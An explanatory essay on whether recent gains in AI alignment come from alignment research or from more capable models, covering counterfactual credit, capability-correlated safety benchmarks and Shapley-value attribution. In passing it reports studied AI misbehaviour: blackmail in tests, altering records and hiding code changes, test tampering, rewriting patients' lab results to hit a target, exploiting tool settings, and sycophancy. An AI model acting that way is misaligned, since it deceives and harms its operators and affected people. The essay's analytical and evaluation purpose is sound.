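# How much alignment progress is owed to alignment research, and how much to more capable models

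## What it means to credit an alignment agenda

AI alignment means getting AI systems to act as their developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. An alignment agenda is a years-long line of alignment research with a stated approach, such as learning from human feedback or reverse-engineering the inside of neural networks. In recent years, language models have improved on many alignment tests while also becoming far more capable at almost everything else. Either the research or the greater capability could explain the better scores, and experts disagree about which deserves the credit.

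The computer scientist Boaz Barak wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that more capable models have also been more aligned "across multiple measures", though not by enough to match the higher stakes. Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, fits this pattern. Anthropic described it as its most capable model so far, and Transformer, a publication that covers AI and its politics, reported that the company also considered it its best-aligned. But capability and alignment do not always rise together. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had the best results yet on its automated behavioural audit, ahead of Mythos 5. In September it found that Mythos 5.1, its most capable model at the time, was slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour. A slight difference on an imperfect test could be noise, but it is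 some evidence against the view that alignment scores only measure capability.

People are already making decisions that depend on the answer. Lynette Bye reported two cases in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026). Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he thinks current strategies will be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He had once thought it likely that humanity would lose control of its future if alignment methods stayed as they were, as he wrote in an undated Future of Life Institute profile, *Adrià Garriga Alonso*. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026. The lower figure assumes no further progress on alignment.

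Whether these conclusions are sound depends partly on what caused the improvement. If it came mostly from stronger base models, the next generation should improve further whether or not anyone stays in the field. If it came mostly from alignment research, a researcher who leaves because things are going well is giving up the work that made them go well. An intermediate position, probably closest to what Garriga-Alonso told Transformer, is that existing methods matter a lot but further speculative ones would add little. An agenda can deserve a lot of credit for past results even if another year of work on it would add almost nothing, and the reverse is also possible.

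Other researchers accept much of the same good news but draw the opposite practical lesson. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, called most current models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) but was still very worried about future ones. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that risk seems "very elastic to how much people try". The dispute is therefore only partly about how well models behave today, and much of it is about why they behave well.

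### Where good behaviour could come from

Developers first train a neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of human writing. The resulting base model only continues text. Given a question, it may answer, add more questions, or produce an insult a forum user might type, because human writing contains all of these.

Post-training is everything developers do to the base model to shape its behaviour or skills. The best-known alignment method at this stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare outputs and choose the ones they prefer. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Much other post-training is meant to improve skills, for instance by rewarding the model for writing code that passes tests.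 This can make behaviour worse, because the model can also earn the reward by tampering with the tests.

Interpretability research studies a network's internal activity to work out how it produces its outputs. The direct result is understanding, or a way to detect problems, so an interpretability agenda can succeed without any model behaving better. Anyone who credits such an agenda with better-behaved models needs to explain how that understanding or detection led to the better behavior.

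Scale means the size of a model together with the data and computing power used to train it. More scale tends to raise general capability, the common factor behind a model's scores on many tests of knowledge and reasoning. People in this dispute often treat "scale did it" and "the base model did it" as the same claim, which hides the effect of the kind of data a model learns from. As Bye recounts in Transformer, leading researchers were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever learn human values. The dominant approach then had systems learn by trial and error in simulated environments; the Go program AlphaGo Zero learned from millions of games against itself. Then pretraining on human text took over. If models now start out with a fair grasp of what people value, a good part of the reason may be the text they learn from rather than their size, since making a Go program a thousand times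 larger would presumably not have given it that grasp.

### Four claims that people run together

Suppose that a model from 2023 deceives its user in 30% of test conversations. A team spends three years on a training method against deception, a developer uses the method on a new model in 2026, and the rate is now 4%. The team's supporters announce that the agenda worked. They could mean any of four things:

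1. The hoped-for result occurred.
2. The agenda's method produced it.
3. It would not have occurred, or only later, without the agenda.
4. Someone forecast it correctly.

The result can occur without the method causing it. If the developer retrains the 2026 model without the team's method, changes nothing else and finds 4% again, then the new base model or some other part of post-training caused the result.

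The method can also produce the result even if the agenda wasn't necessary. Suppose the run without the method gives 20% deception, so the method cuts it to 4%. If a second team had independently found the same method and was about to publish it, deception would have fallen to 4% even without the agenda.

Finally, an agenda can be necessary for a result that forecasters didn't expect. Suppose there was no second team, so the low rate of deception depended on the first team's work, and forecasters in 2023 gave a rate below 5% only a one-in-twenty chance. They were badly wrong, even though the agenda was necessary. A forecaster who gave the same event a 90% chance does well in every one of these histories, including the one in which the method did nothing, because the forecast was about the rate of deception and not its cause.

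Even establishing that the result occurred takes work. OpenAI writes in *How we measure alignment* (2026) that "we cannot claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it." The company uses fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, and it describes where each falls short. Rinehart's *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026) describes one such audit, in which an auditor model holds realistic, multi-turn conversations with a target model to try to draw out deception, sabotage and other bad behaviour, and a separate judge model scores the exchange.

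A good score in this kind of audit supports a claim about the scenarios tested and a weaker claim about everything else. Anthropic's models improved substantially on a set of tests in which earlier models had resorted to blackmail. But Anthropic reported in July 2026 that when researchers explored other simulated settings, they found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. An agenda might therefore deserve credit only for reducing blackmail in the original tests, and not for stopping models from harming their operators in general.

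A model can behave better than earlier ones and still be less safe. Anthropic's best-aligned model of April 2026 was also, by the company's own account in Transformer, the one that "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it had released, because a more capable system can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. Saying that an agenda lowered risk is therefore a bigger claim than saying it lowered the rate of misbehaviour.

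### Choosing the comparator

Anyone who claims that an agenda made a difference is comparing what happened with something that did not happen. The comparator is that specific alternative, either a different history or a different method. The agenda's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and the comparator. People often leave the comparator unstated, and two people can agree on every fact about an agenda but disagree about how much credit it deserves because they have different comparators in mind.

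Suppose, in the same example, that a simpler method, training the model to imitate good conversations, would have reduced deception to 7%. We would then credit the same agenda as follows.

| Comparator | Deception rate in the alternative history | Credit to the agenda |
|---|---|---|
| No method at all | 20% | 16 percentage points |
| The next-best method | 7% | 3 percentage points |
| The same method, adopted 18 months later, with the next-best method until then | 7% for 18 months, then 4% | 3 percentage points for 18 months, then none |
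| The same work done by others at the same time | 4% | None |

A headline would most likely report the 26-point drop between the 2023 model and the 2026 model, which is not one of these figures. Ten of those points, from 30% to 20%, came from whatever else changed between the two models.

When comparing a method with "no method at all", it is fairer to withhold only that method and keep the rest of post-training. A raw base model is not an assistant, so it is a poor stand-in for a 2026 model trained without one method.

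The right comparison depends on the decision. A developer considering dropping the method needs to know what would happen without it, while one choosing between two techniques needs to compare the two. A funder, or a researcher choosing a career, most needs to know how much later the work would have happened without them and how good its replacement would have been, because their contribution usually leads to an earlier or better version of something that would have existed eventually.

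The credit RLHF gets depends heavily on what it is compared with. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, made several of these comparisons in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He considered RLHF valuable compared with doing nothing, because it fixes basic problems that are ubiquitous in pretrained models. He saw much less value in it compared with the next-best method. He wrote that imitation learning "works nearly as well" for making products useful, and he thought people overestimate how much RLHF changes a system's behaviour relative to the techniques that would have replaced it.

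Christiano said in the comments that the argument he found most compelling against the work's impact was that it could have waited. Most of the follow-up research to RLHF had not worked well on models of GPT-3's generation and seemed to start working only later, so researchers could have waited until people did it anyway and spent the time on approaches better suited to small models. He also thought it "increasingly overdetermined" that others would have developed RLHF, meaning that there were enough separate reasons for it to happen without his group.

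Christiano still defended the work, largely on the grounds that researchers find it hard to make progress on the more difficult alignment problems until somebody has built the basic solution. Someone who judges the work only by how models behave would miss both this contribution and a possible harm. Some of the critics he was answering held that RLHF made AI more profitable and so hastened dangerous capabilities.

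The replacement argument is the hardest to check because it concerns what other people would have done. A critic in the same discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* objected that Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab to have set up an RLHF pipeline, and that many of its staff were the same people. Christiano replied that if others had not adopted RLHF, it would most likely be because cruder alternatives worked just as well. If he is right, the replacement comparator and the next-best comparator give nearly the same answer, and RLHF gets little credit under either for how models behave. The critic's objection is strong if the alternatives would have worked less well.

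Commercial incentives matter less to an agenda's credit than they seem to. Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI observed in the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* that no law requires developers to use RLHF, but that a developer who didn't would be at a disadvantage. Rinehart argues more generally that competition to release models has created strong incentives to build better alignment tools. Both observations are good evidence that companies will adopt a useful method once it exists, but weaker evidence about when someone else would have invented it, which determines how much credit an agenda deserves for timing.

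The supply of possible replacements is also growing. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents assigned to devise fixes for ten alignment failures had found methods that outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. The best method also remained effective on a model 4.5 times larger. Losing any one human team may now delay post-training fixes like these only briefly. The same may not be true of alignment research as a whole, because the agents worked towards measurable targets, and choosing what to measure is a large part of an agenda. The agents' success also makes credit harder to divide between research and capability, because more capable models contributed by doing the research.

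### Three broad answers, and an order of work

Some people mostly credit scale. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Garriga-Alonso argues roughly that base models learn what people count as good and bad by training on more and more human text, and that fairly light post-training is then enough to elicit that knowledge.

Others mostly credit the agenda. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike of Anthropic argues that heavier training for skill made several models of early 2025 behave worse, and that simple interventions aimed at particular failures then reversed this.

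A third view is that the result needed both alignment research and a capable model, so credit can't simply be divided between them. Written principles can guide a model only if it already has some grasp of a concept like "harmless", and a model with that grasp may still do harm until someone trains it not to. Much of the gain is therefore an interaction, meaning that it appears only when both causes are present.

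These answers need not hold across the board: RLHF in 2022 and the fixes of 2025 could have different ones. For any particular claim, a judge can work in this order:

1. Name the result and the test behind it, and check whether it holds on other tests.
2. Check whether scores on that test rise with general capability across many models. If they do, the method may still have helped, but the newer model alone could account for the gain.
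3. Look for a fixed-model comparison, an experiment in which someone applied the method and withheld it while the underlying model stayed the same. Without one, it is mostly guesswork that the method produced the result.
4. Pick the comparator that fits the decision at hand, and state the credit as a difference from it. If the alternative is delay, state how long.
5. Find out whether the method has the same effect on weaker models. If it does not, report the interaction, and give percentages for method and scale only together with the rule used to divide it.
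6. Score any forecasts separately, after the other steps, and do not count a good score as evidence that the agenda caused anything.

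## Testing whether a safety gain is more than a capability gain

A model can score better on an alignment test just because it has become more capable. If it knows more facts and reads questions more carefully, it will pick more true answers on a truthfulness quiz, whether or not anyone has worked on its honesty. One way to check for this is to see whether safety scores rise with general capability across many models. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did this in *Safetywashing*, using dozens of models and about two dozen safety benchmarks. The title is their word for misrepresenting a capability gain as a safety gain.

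### From a table of scores to one correlation

The method has four steps.

1. Collect the scores of $m$ models on $b$ tests of knowledge and reasoning, and arrange them in a benchmark matrix $B$, where $B_{ij}$ is the score of model $i$ on test $j$. Ren and colleagues used twelve such tests, including MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and GSM8K (school maths problems). They analysed 26 chat models, which developers had post-trained for conversation, and separately 27 base models.
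2. Rescale each column to mean 0 and variance 1, so that a test with widely spread raw scores doesn't count for more than the others.
3. Find the first principal component. This is the list of weights $w$, of total length 1, for which the weighted sums of the models' scores differ most from model to model. Each model's capability score is its weighted sum, $c_i = \sum_j B_{ij} w_j$. This one number captured 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' scores and 78.3% in the base models'.
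4. Orient the safety benchmark so that a higher score means safer, and compute the Spearman correlation between it and the capability scores. Spearman correlation compares rankings. If no models tie, it equals $1 - 6\sum d_i^2 / (m(m^2-1))$, where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s rank on capability and its rank on safety.

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 on a safety benchmark. Two models' ranks differ by one place each, so the squared differences sum to 2 and the rank correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. This is the benchmark's capability correlation, which Ren and colleagues would write as 90%.

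The capability score reflects more than model size. Llama-3 8B scored 1.10 and Falcon 40B scored 0.54, although Falcon has five times as many parameters. For most of the models, the researchers also correlated safety scores with the computing power used in training, and usually found similar correlations.

A rank correlation ignores how far apart the models' scores are. If every model scored between 70 and 71 on a safety test, the correlation could still be 100%, but no developer could advertise much progress on it. Ren and colleagues therefore also measured the slope, which is how many points a benchmark score rises as capability rises. A benchmark lends itself to safetywashing when both the correlation and the slope are high.

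### What the correlations looked like

Ren and colleagues offer two reference points for judging whether a correlation is high. Scores on the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admissions tests that measure much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. They counted anything under 40% as low. These are some of the results for chat models:

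| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Answers in multi-turn conversations, graded to match human preferences | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common human misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages; used in research on supervising models stronger than their overseers | 88.8% | 91.6% |
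| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% | −66.8% |

By these standards, the first four benchmarks are hard to tell apart from capability benchmarks. About half of all the safety benchmarks in the study correlated highly with capability.

A negative correlation means that more capable models tended to get worse safety scores. The correlation for sycophancy was −66.8%, so more capable chat models were usually more sycophantic, though this doesn't show that capability causes sycophancy. If a developer's new model is both more capable and less sycophantic, it goes against the earlier trend, so greater capability is a poor explanation for the improvement. For some benchmarks, the negative correlation is almost automatic. The WMDP benchmark tests for knowledge useful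 in making biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and a model gets a lower safety score the more it knows. Its correlations ranged from −81% to −88%.

A benchmark's label is a poor guide to how its scores correlate with capability. Among tests of robustness to hostile inputs, an older set of deliberately tricky language questions had a correlation of 81.5%, while three sets of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) had correlations between −28% and −43%. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may track capability more closely than tests of how a model tends to behave, but warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation.

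Even the scoring rule can change the answer. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better. Write $p$ for the share of answers the model gets right when its confidence is $c$. The score then splits into two parts:

$$\text{Brier} = E[(p - c)^2] + E[p(1 - p)]$$

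The Brier score combines calibration error with a second part that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. For example, a model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time has perfect calibration, as does one that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time, but the first has a Brier score of 0.24 and the second about 0.05. In the chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, while a measure based on calibration error alone correlated at 20.1%. The Brier score may still work for comparing two calibration methods on a single model, but across models it mostly reflects accuracy.

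### The bitter lesson argument

Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that scale won't fix. They build on what AI researchers call the bitter lesson, which is that as computing power gets exponentially cheaper, methods that make the best use of a fixed amount of it lose out to methods that can make use of more.

Suppose a benchmark measures something we want, such as not repeating misconceptions, and scores on it rise with capability. Developers will make models more capable anyway, because capability is a large part of what they sell, so the next generation will probably do better even if nobody works on misconceptions. A researcher who spends two years getting the same improvement out of today's models has mostly made it arrive a little sooner. Scaling doesn't make work on jailbreaks or sycophancy redundant in this way, because more capable models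 were no better on those tests, and often worse.

This argument applies even if the benchmark is good and safety is distinct from capability. If truthfulness is a distinct and valuable property but always improves along with capability, research aimed at it still has little counterfactual impact. The argument also doesn't imply that more capable models are safer overall, and Ren and colleagues cite the WMDP results as a warning against that conclusion.

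They add that researchers should judge a new safety technique partly by whether it makes safety improve with scale, so that later models become safer without further work. This is good advice, but following it would make the correlation harder to use for assigning credit. If every developer adopted such a technique, scores on the safety benchmark would become highly correlated with capabilities. An observer who saw only the correlation would then credit scale for improvements that the technique had made possible.

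### Why a high correlation does not assign credit

Newer models are usually both more capable and more heavily safety-trained. A chat model from 2024 was typically trained with more computing power than one from 2022, and it also had the benefit of two more years of alignment research, more preference data and more testing by people trying to make it misbehave. Capability and safety scores would have risen together even if safety training had caused the entire safety gain, so a correlation between them across such models can't show how much of the gain came from capability.

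Base models provide a partial check because they have had no post-training, so differences in post-training can't explain their results. Among these models, TruthfulQA still correlated with capability at 69.7%, MT-Bench at 64.2% and sycophancy at −65.6%. A good part of the TruthfulQA trend therefore probably existed before assistant training, and larger models were probably becoming more sycophantic even without feedback from human raters who prefer agreement. But base models differ in their training text as well as their scale, and these correlations don't show how much post-training adds to any improvement in the base models.

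An example shows how far the problem can distort credit. Suppose a developer's new model scores 20 points higher than its predecessor on both a safety test and a capability index. An analyst fits a line through earlier models and finds that each extra point of capability went with 0.8 extra points of safety. Since 0.8 × 20 = 16, the analyst concludes that capability explains 16 of the 20 points of safety gain and credits the new alignment method with the other 4.

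The mistake is in treating the slope as the effect of capability. Suppose that the change in the safety score between models depends on the change in capability, $\Delta C$, and the change in the amount of safety training, $\Delta T$:

$$\Delta S = \beta\,\Delta C + \gamma\,\Delta T$$

Here $\beta$ is what a point of capability adds when safety training stays the same, and $\gamma$ is what a unit of safety training adds when capability stays the same. If developers have been adding $\delta$ units of safety training with every point of capability, a line fitted to capability alone will have the slope $\beta + \gamma\delta$. The analyst sees only this sum, 0.8, which many combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma\delta$ could produce.

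| How the past slope of 0.8 arose ($\beta + \gamma\delta$) | Points from capability | Points from the usual increase in safety training | Points left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 + 0 | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.3 + 0.5 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| 0 + 0.8 | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| −0.2 + 1.0 | −4 | 20 | 4 |

The analyst's data would look the same in every row. In the last row, capability makes behaviour worse, and safety training both offsets that damage and produces the whole improvement. The remaining 4 points show only how far the new model beats what we'd expect from earlier models of the same capability. Depending on the row, safety training as a whole could account for 4 to 24 points, and even the 4 could be noise or the result of better pretraining data.

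Adding more models to the regression doesn't help if capability and safety training always rise together. It would help to include models that break this pattern, such as very capable ones with little safety training, or to measure directly how much safety training each model received. Developers rarely publish enough information to do either. Some alignment training also raises capability scores, so controlling for capability removes part of that training's effect.

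A correlation near zero is more informative than a high one, since it weakens the claim that a newer model would have improved anyway. It isn't conclusive either, because capability might help while some other part of training, such as rewarding answers that please users, hurts by the same amount.

The objection also weakens the bitter lesson argument, though it doesn't refute it. The advice to leave a problem to scale is sound if $\beta$ is large, but we observe only the sum $\beta + \gamma\delta$. If $\gamma\delta$ produced most of the trend, scores would stop rising once researchers took the advice and developers stopped adding safety training for that problem. The distinction hardly matters for predicting next year's scores, as long as developers keep adding safety training as before.

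Ren and colleagues doubt that a norm of holding the model constant in comparisons would last, though it is the natural remedy. Early researchers on robustness to corrupted images proposed measures that controlled for capability, but later researchers gradually stopped using them. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions with clear answers to compare with the ambiguous ones that test for bias. Scores on the clear questions have a 76.8% correlation with capability, yet Google DeepMind has reported them as a safety metric. Once a benchmark that correlates with capability becomes popular, the easiest way to raise the score is to build a more capable model. Ren and colleagues prefer benchmarks designed to remove capability from the score, as the calibration-only measure does.

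### A broader behavioural test

Most of the benchmarks from 2024 consist of short questions. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) used 904 scenarios that put a model under pressure, often over several turns. In one, a user cites experience at a startup accelerator to get the model to take back a correct criticism of a business plan. An AI judge scored 24 models from nine developers on 37 behaviours, and its scores agreed well with human ratings. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others, and a single component accounted for 60.2% of the variation.

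Petrova and Burden then compared this general alignment factor with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many capability benchmarks into one scale. The correlation was 0.72, which squares to 0.52, so capability statistically accounts for about half of the variation in alignment between models. As in the worked example, this doesn't mean that scale deserves half of the credit, because the half associated with capability includes the effect of any safety training that came with it, and the other half includes noise and every other difference between developers.

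The figure is also imprecise, because only 19 of the models had an index score. A standard 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.72 with 19 data points runs from about 0.4 to 0.9, or from 16% to 78% of the variation.

Some results suggest the developer matters a lot. Mistral Large 3 came last with 2.92 out of 5, just behind Mistral Small 3.2 at 3.05. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B came seventh with 3.82, well ahead of Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B at 3.45. Closed models beat open ones by 0.65 points on average, and Petrova and Burden think greater investment in alignment training is the likely reason. They also acknowledge that the general factor could be an artefact of developers applying similar training to many behaviours at once.

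### Comparing sizes and generations within a family

Developers may train their models differently, so it makes sense to compare models from the same developer. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) did so with 40 simulated workplace tasks in which an agent is under pressure to hit a target. In one task, an agent has to recruit 50 eligible patients for a clinical trial but finds only 30. One model rewrote the lab results of 25 other patients so that they would qualify. Each task comes in two wordings, which makes 80 runs per model. The 2026 version of the benchmark covers two model families at two sizes.

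The larger model behaved worse in one family and better in the other. OpenAI's gpt-oss committed violations in 28.8% of runs at 20 billion parameters and 36.2% at 120 billion. For Alibaba's Qwen3.6, the rate fell from 43.8% in the 27-billion-parameter model to 28.8% in the much larger Max-Preview. Li and colleagues found a plausible mechanism for the gpt-oss result. The larger model explored its environment more, read the source code of its tools and found settings it could exploit, while the smaller one ran the tools as they were and accepted the result.

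The evidence for harm from size is weaker than the percentages suggest. In 66 of the 80 gpt-oss pairs, both models had the same outcome. The larger model was worse in ten of the rest and better in four. If size made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time. The Qwen split was thirteen to one in favour of the larger model, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time. Both figures treat the runs as independent, which is a generous assumption because each task appears twice. The Qwen models are also the least comparable, because one is open-weight and the other is proprietary. Li and colleagues assume that training methods are the same within a family, and they say their benchmark doesn't support causal claims about training.

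They also compared nine models with their predecessors. The violation rate fell in five cases and rose in four. Only two changes were clearly larger than sampling noise, and both were increases, from 40.0% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and 4.20 and from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. In three of the families whose rate fell, the average severity of the misbehaviour also fell by more than noise would explain. Successive models usually gain in both capability and safety training, so the two increases count against the expectation that either one reliably improves behaviour.

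In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models continue misconduct already present in their conversation history. They found that release date predicted good behaviour better than size did. The smaller but newer Claude 4.5 Haiku avoided further misconduct about 91% of the time, compared with about 76% for the larger Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The researchers think newer safety training is the likely cause, but they list other possibilities, including that newer models are better at recognising misconduct, at noticing that someone else wrote the earlier messages, or at recognising tests.

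### Applying one recipe at every size

The confounding would be much smaller if somebody gave models of every size the same safety training. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, did this in a small study with a preregistered plan, meaning one filed before the results were in. The study measures how much training it takes to bring a given kind of misbehaviour down to a fixed target. Canale calls this the alignment burden and models it as

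$$B_r(N) = a_r N^{\alpha_r}$$

where $N$ is the model's size and $r$ is the kind of misbehaviour. If the exponent $\alpha_r$ is below 1, the computing power needed for the correction grows more slowly than the model does. If it is above 1, the correction takes up a growing share of a budget proportional to size.

The main experiment used seven Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

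| Misbehaviour | Rate before correction, smallest to largest model | Exponent (interval used for the verdict) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers on TruthfulQA | 53% to 12% | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) | Burden grows more slowly than size |
| Risky answers about power, survival and wealth | Between 37% and 48% throughout | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | Burden grows more slowly than size |
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | 61% to 96% | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) | Undetermined |

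Sycophancy is the most instructive case for assigning credit. Before correction, larger models were much more sycophantic, which fits the negative correlation that Ren and colleagues found. But in two extra runs at 72 billion parameters, the model needed only 128 to 256 training examples to meet the target. So scale can worsen a problem that a modest amount of training removes. If developers do this training before release, the correlation across finished chat models will depend on how hard each developer tried, and could be positive or negative.

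For false answers, by contrast, much of the larger models' apparent advantage came from their lower starting rates. The largest model started at 12% and the target was 10%, so scale had achieved most of the reduction before the correction began. When Canale instead measured how much training it took to halve each model's own starting rate, the exponent rose to 0.57, with an interval from 0.10 to 1.00, and the verdict became undetermined.

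Canale also reanalysed public data on text classifiers of up to 2.6 billion parameters that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. On the main task, the computing power needed to bring the attack success rate below 10% grew as $N^{0.60}$, and all 16 runs reached that target. With a weaker training recipe, the attack still succeeded at least 15% of the time at every model size tested, so using a bigger model within that range did not make up for the weaker method.

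These results come from small models by current standards. The Qwen models answered two-choice questions, and Canale trained small add-on modules rather than the full networks. Both findings of slower growth held in a second family, Qwen3, but only up to 14 billion parameters, and one of them depended on the smallest model. In the main experiment, the cost rose faster among the larger models than among the smaller ones, so the favourable exponents may not hold for frontier models.

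Canale also warns that a fixed judge or attacker may catch a smaller share of a stronger model's failures, which would make scale look more helpful than it is. This problem affects every comparison across capability levels.

### What each design can identify

| Design | What it can identify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation across chat models (Ren and colleagues; Petrova and Burden) | Whether a model's safety score is unusual for its capability | Whether capability or the accompanying safety training raised the scores |
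| Correlation across base models (Ren and colleagues) | Whether a trend exists before any post-training | Whether size or training text produced it, and how much post-training adds |
| Two sizes within a family (Li and colleagues) | Whether the larger model behaves better on the same tasks | Whether the developer trained both in the same way |
| Older and newer models (Li and colleagues; Wang and colleagues) | Whether newer models behave better on the test | Which of the many changes between releases was responsible |
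| One recipe at every size (Canale) | Where each size starts, and how much of that training it needs | Whether other recipes, larger models or open-ended tasks would give the same pattern |

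## Dividing a joint result between method and scale

Suppose a team runs an experiment that few developers publish. The team takes a small model and a large one, trains one copy of each with an alignment method, leaves another copy of each unchanged, and scores all four on a safety test from 0 to 100.

| | Without the method | With the method | What the method adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 20 | 35 | 15 |
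| Large model | 30 | 80 | 50 |
| What scale adds | 10 | 45 | |

These scores are invented and free of noise, so there is nothing to dispute about what happened. The score rises by 60 points from the small plain model to the large model with the method. The method alone adds 15 points and scale alone adds 10, which leaves 35 points that appear only when both are present. This is the interaction:

$$(80-30)-(35-20) = (80-35)-(30-20) = 35$$

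The left side is how much more the method adds on a large model than on a small one, and the right side is how much more scale adds once the method is in place. The two are always equal, so the scores are no more evidence that scale made the method work than that the method made scale useful. Anthropic found an interaction like this when it had people attack its models in 2022. RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while plain models did not.

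The size of an interaction depends on whether gains are measured in points or as ratios. If the large model had scored 52.5 with the method, the method would have multiplied both models' scores by 1.75, so there would be no interaction in ratios but an interaction of 7.5 in points. With the actual score of 80, there is an interaction on either measure.

### Credit for what removal would cost

If we credit each cause with the points we would lose without it, the credits can add up to more than the total gain. Without the method, the large model's score falls from 80 to 30, so the method gets 50 points. Without scale, the score falls from 80 to 35, so scale gets 45. The credits total 95 points, but the method and scale together raised the score by only 60.

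Both calculations are correct. The alignment team can truthfully say that 50 of the 60 points depended on its method, and the team that built the larger model can say that 45 depended on scale. The two figures can't be added as shares of the total, because removing either cause loses the whole 35-point interaction, and the sum counts those points twice. Crediting each cause only with what it does alone accounts for 25 points and leaves the other 35 unassigned.

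### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide joint gains in the early 1950s. Imagine that the causes arrive one at a time, and credit each with whatever it adds on arrival. Then average over every order in which they could have arrived:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\sigma}\left[v(P_i^{\sigma}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\sigma})\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of causes, $\sigma$ is one order in which they can be added, $P_i^{\sigma}$ is the set of causes added before cause $i$ in that order, and $v$ is the gain over the small plain model when only the listed causes are present.

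The two causes can be added in either order. If the method comes first, it adds 15 and scale then adds 45. If scale comes first, it adds 10 and the method then adds 50.

- Method: (15 + 50) / 2 = 32.5 points
- Scale: (45 + 10) / 2 = 27.5 points

Each cause's share is its effect alone plus half of the interaction (17.5 points). The shares now sum to 60 points, and the method accounts for 54% of that total.

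Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used Shapley values because the credit for each cause otherwise depends on the order in which an analyst swaps the old inputs for the new ones. Shapley values are also the only way to divide credit that always satisfies four conditions: the shares sum to the total, causes that contribute identically get equal shares, a cause that never adds anything gets nothing, and a cause's share of two results combined is the sum of its shares of each.

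In practice, the hard part is getting the scores. A developer comparing its old model with its new one usually knows only the 20 and the 80, which are consistent with any division of the 60 points. To divide them, it needs all four scores, or a statistical model good enough to estimate the missing ones. With three causes, it needs eight scores.

### One cause becomes two

The four conditions don't specify what counts as one cause. Scale, for instance, consists of training data and computing power. Suppose that increasing either one has no effect unless the other increases too. The four models still score 20, 30, 35 and 80, but there are now three causes (method, data and computing power), which can arrive in six orders.

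| Order of arrival | Method adds | Data adds | Compute adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method, data, compute | 15 | 0 | 45 |
| Method, compute, data | 15 | 45 | 0 |
| Data, method, compute | 15 | 0 | 45 |
| Compute, method, data | 15 | 45 | 0 |
| Data, compute, method | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Compute, data, method | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 26.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

A different accounting choice alone has reduced the method's share from 32.5 points to 26.7, or from 54% of the credit to 44%. Anyone who had said that alignment research deserved most of the credit would have to withdraw the claim.

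This happens because the Shapley value splits each part of a joint gain equally among the causes required to produce it. *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) sets out the underlying mathematics, in which any joint gain divides into such parts in exactly one way. The 35 points of interaction used to require two causes and now require three, so the method is credited with a third of them instead of half.

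The alignment team can raise its share in the same way. If it counts human preference data and a reward model, each useless without the other, as two causes and scale as one, the method gets 15 + (2/3 × 35) = 38.3 points, or 64%. So an honest analyst could report 44%, 54% or 64% from the same four scores.

Buyers of training data face a practical version of this problem, because one supplier can pose as several. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) gives a case in which three submitted identities get a third each, so a supplier who controls two collects two thirds. It also proves that no rule can both give exact Shapley shares to the submitted identities and resist false names in every case. Extra information, such as verified identities, can make resistance possible.

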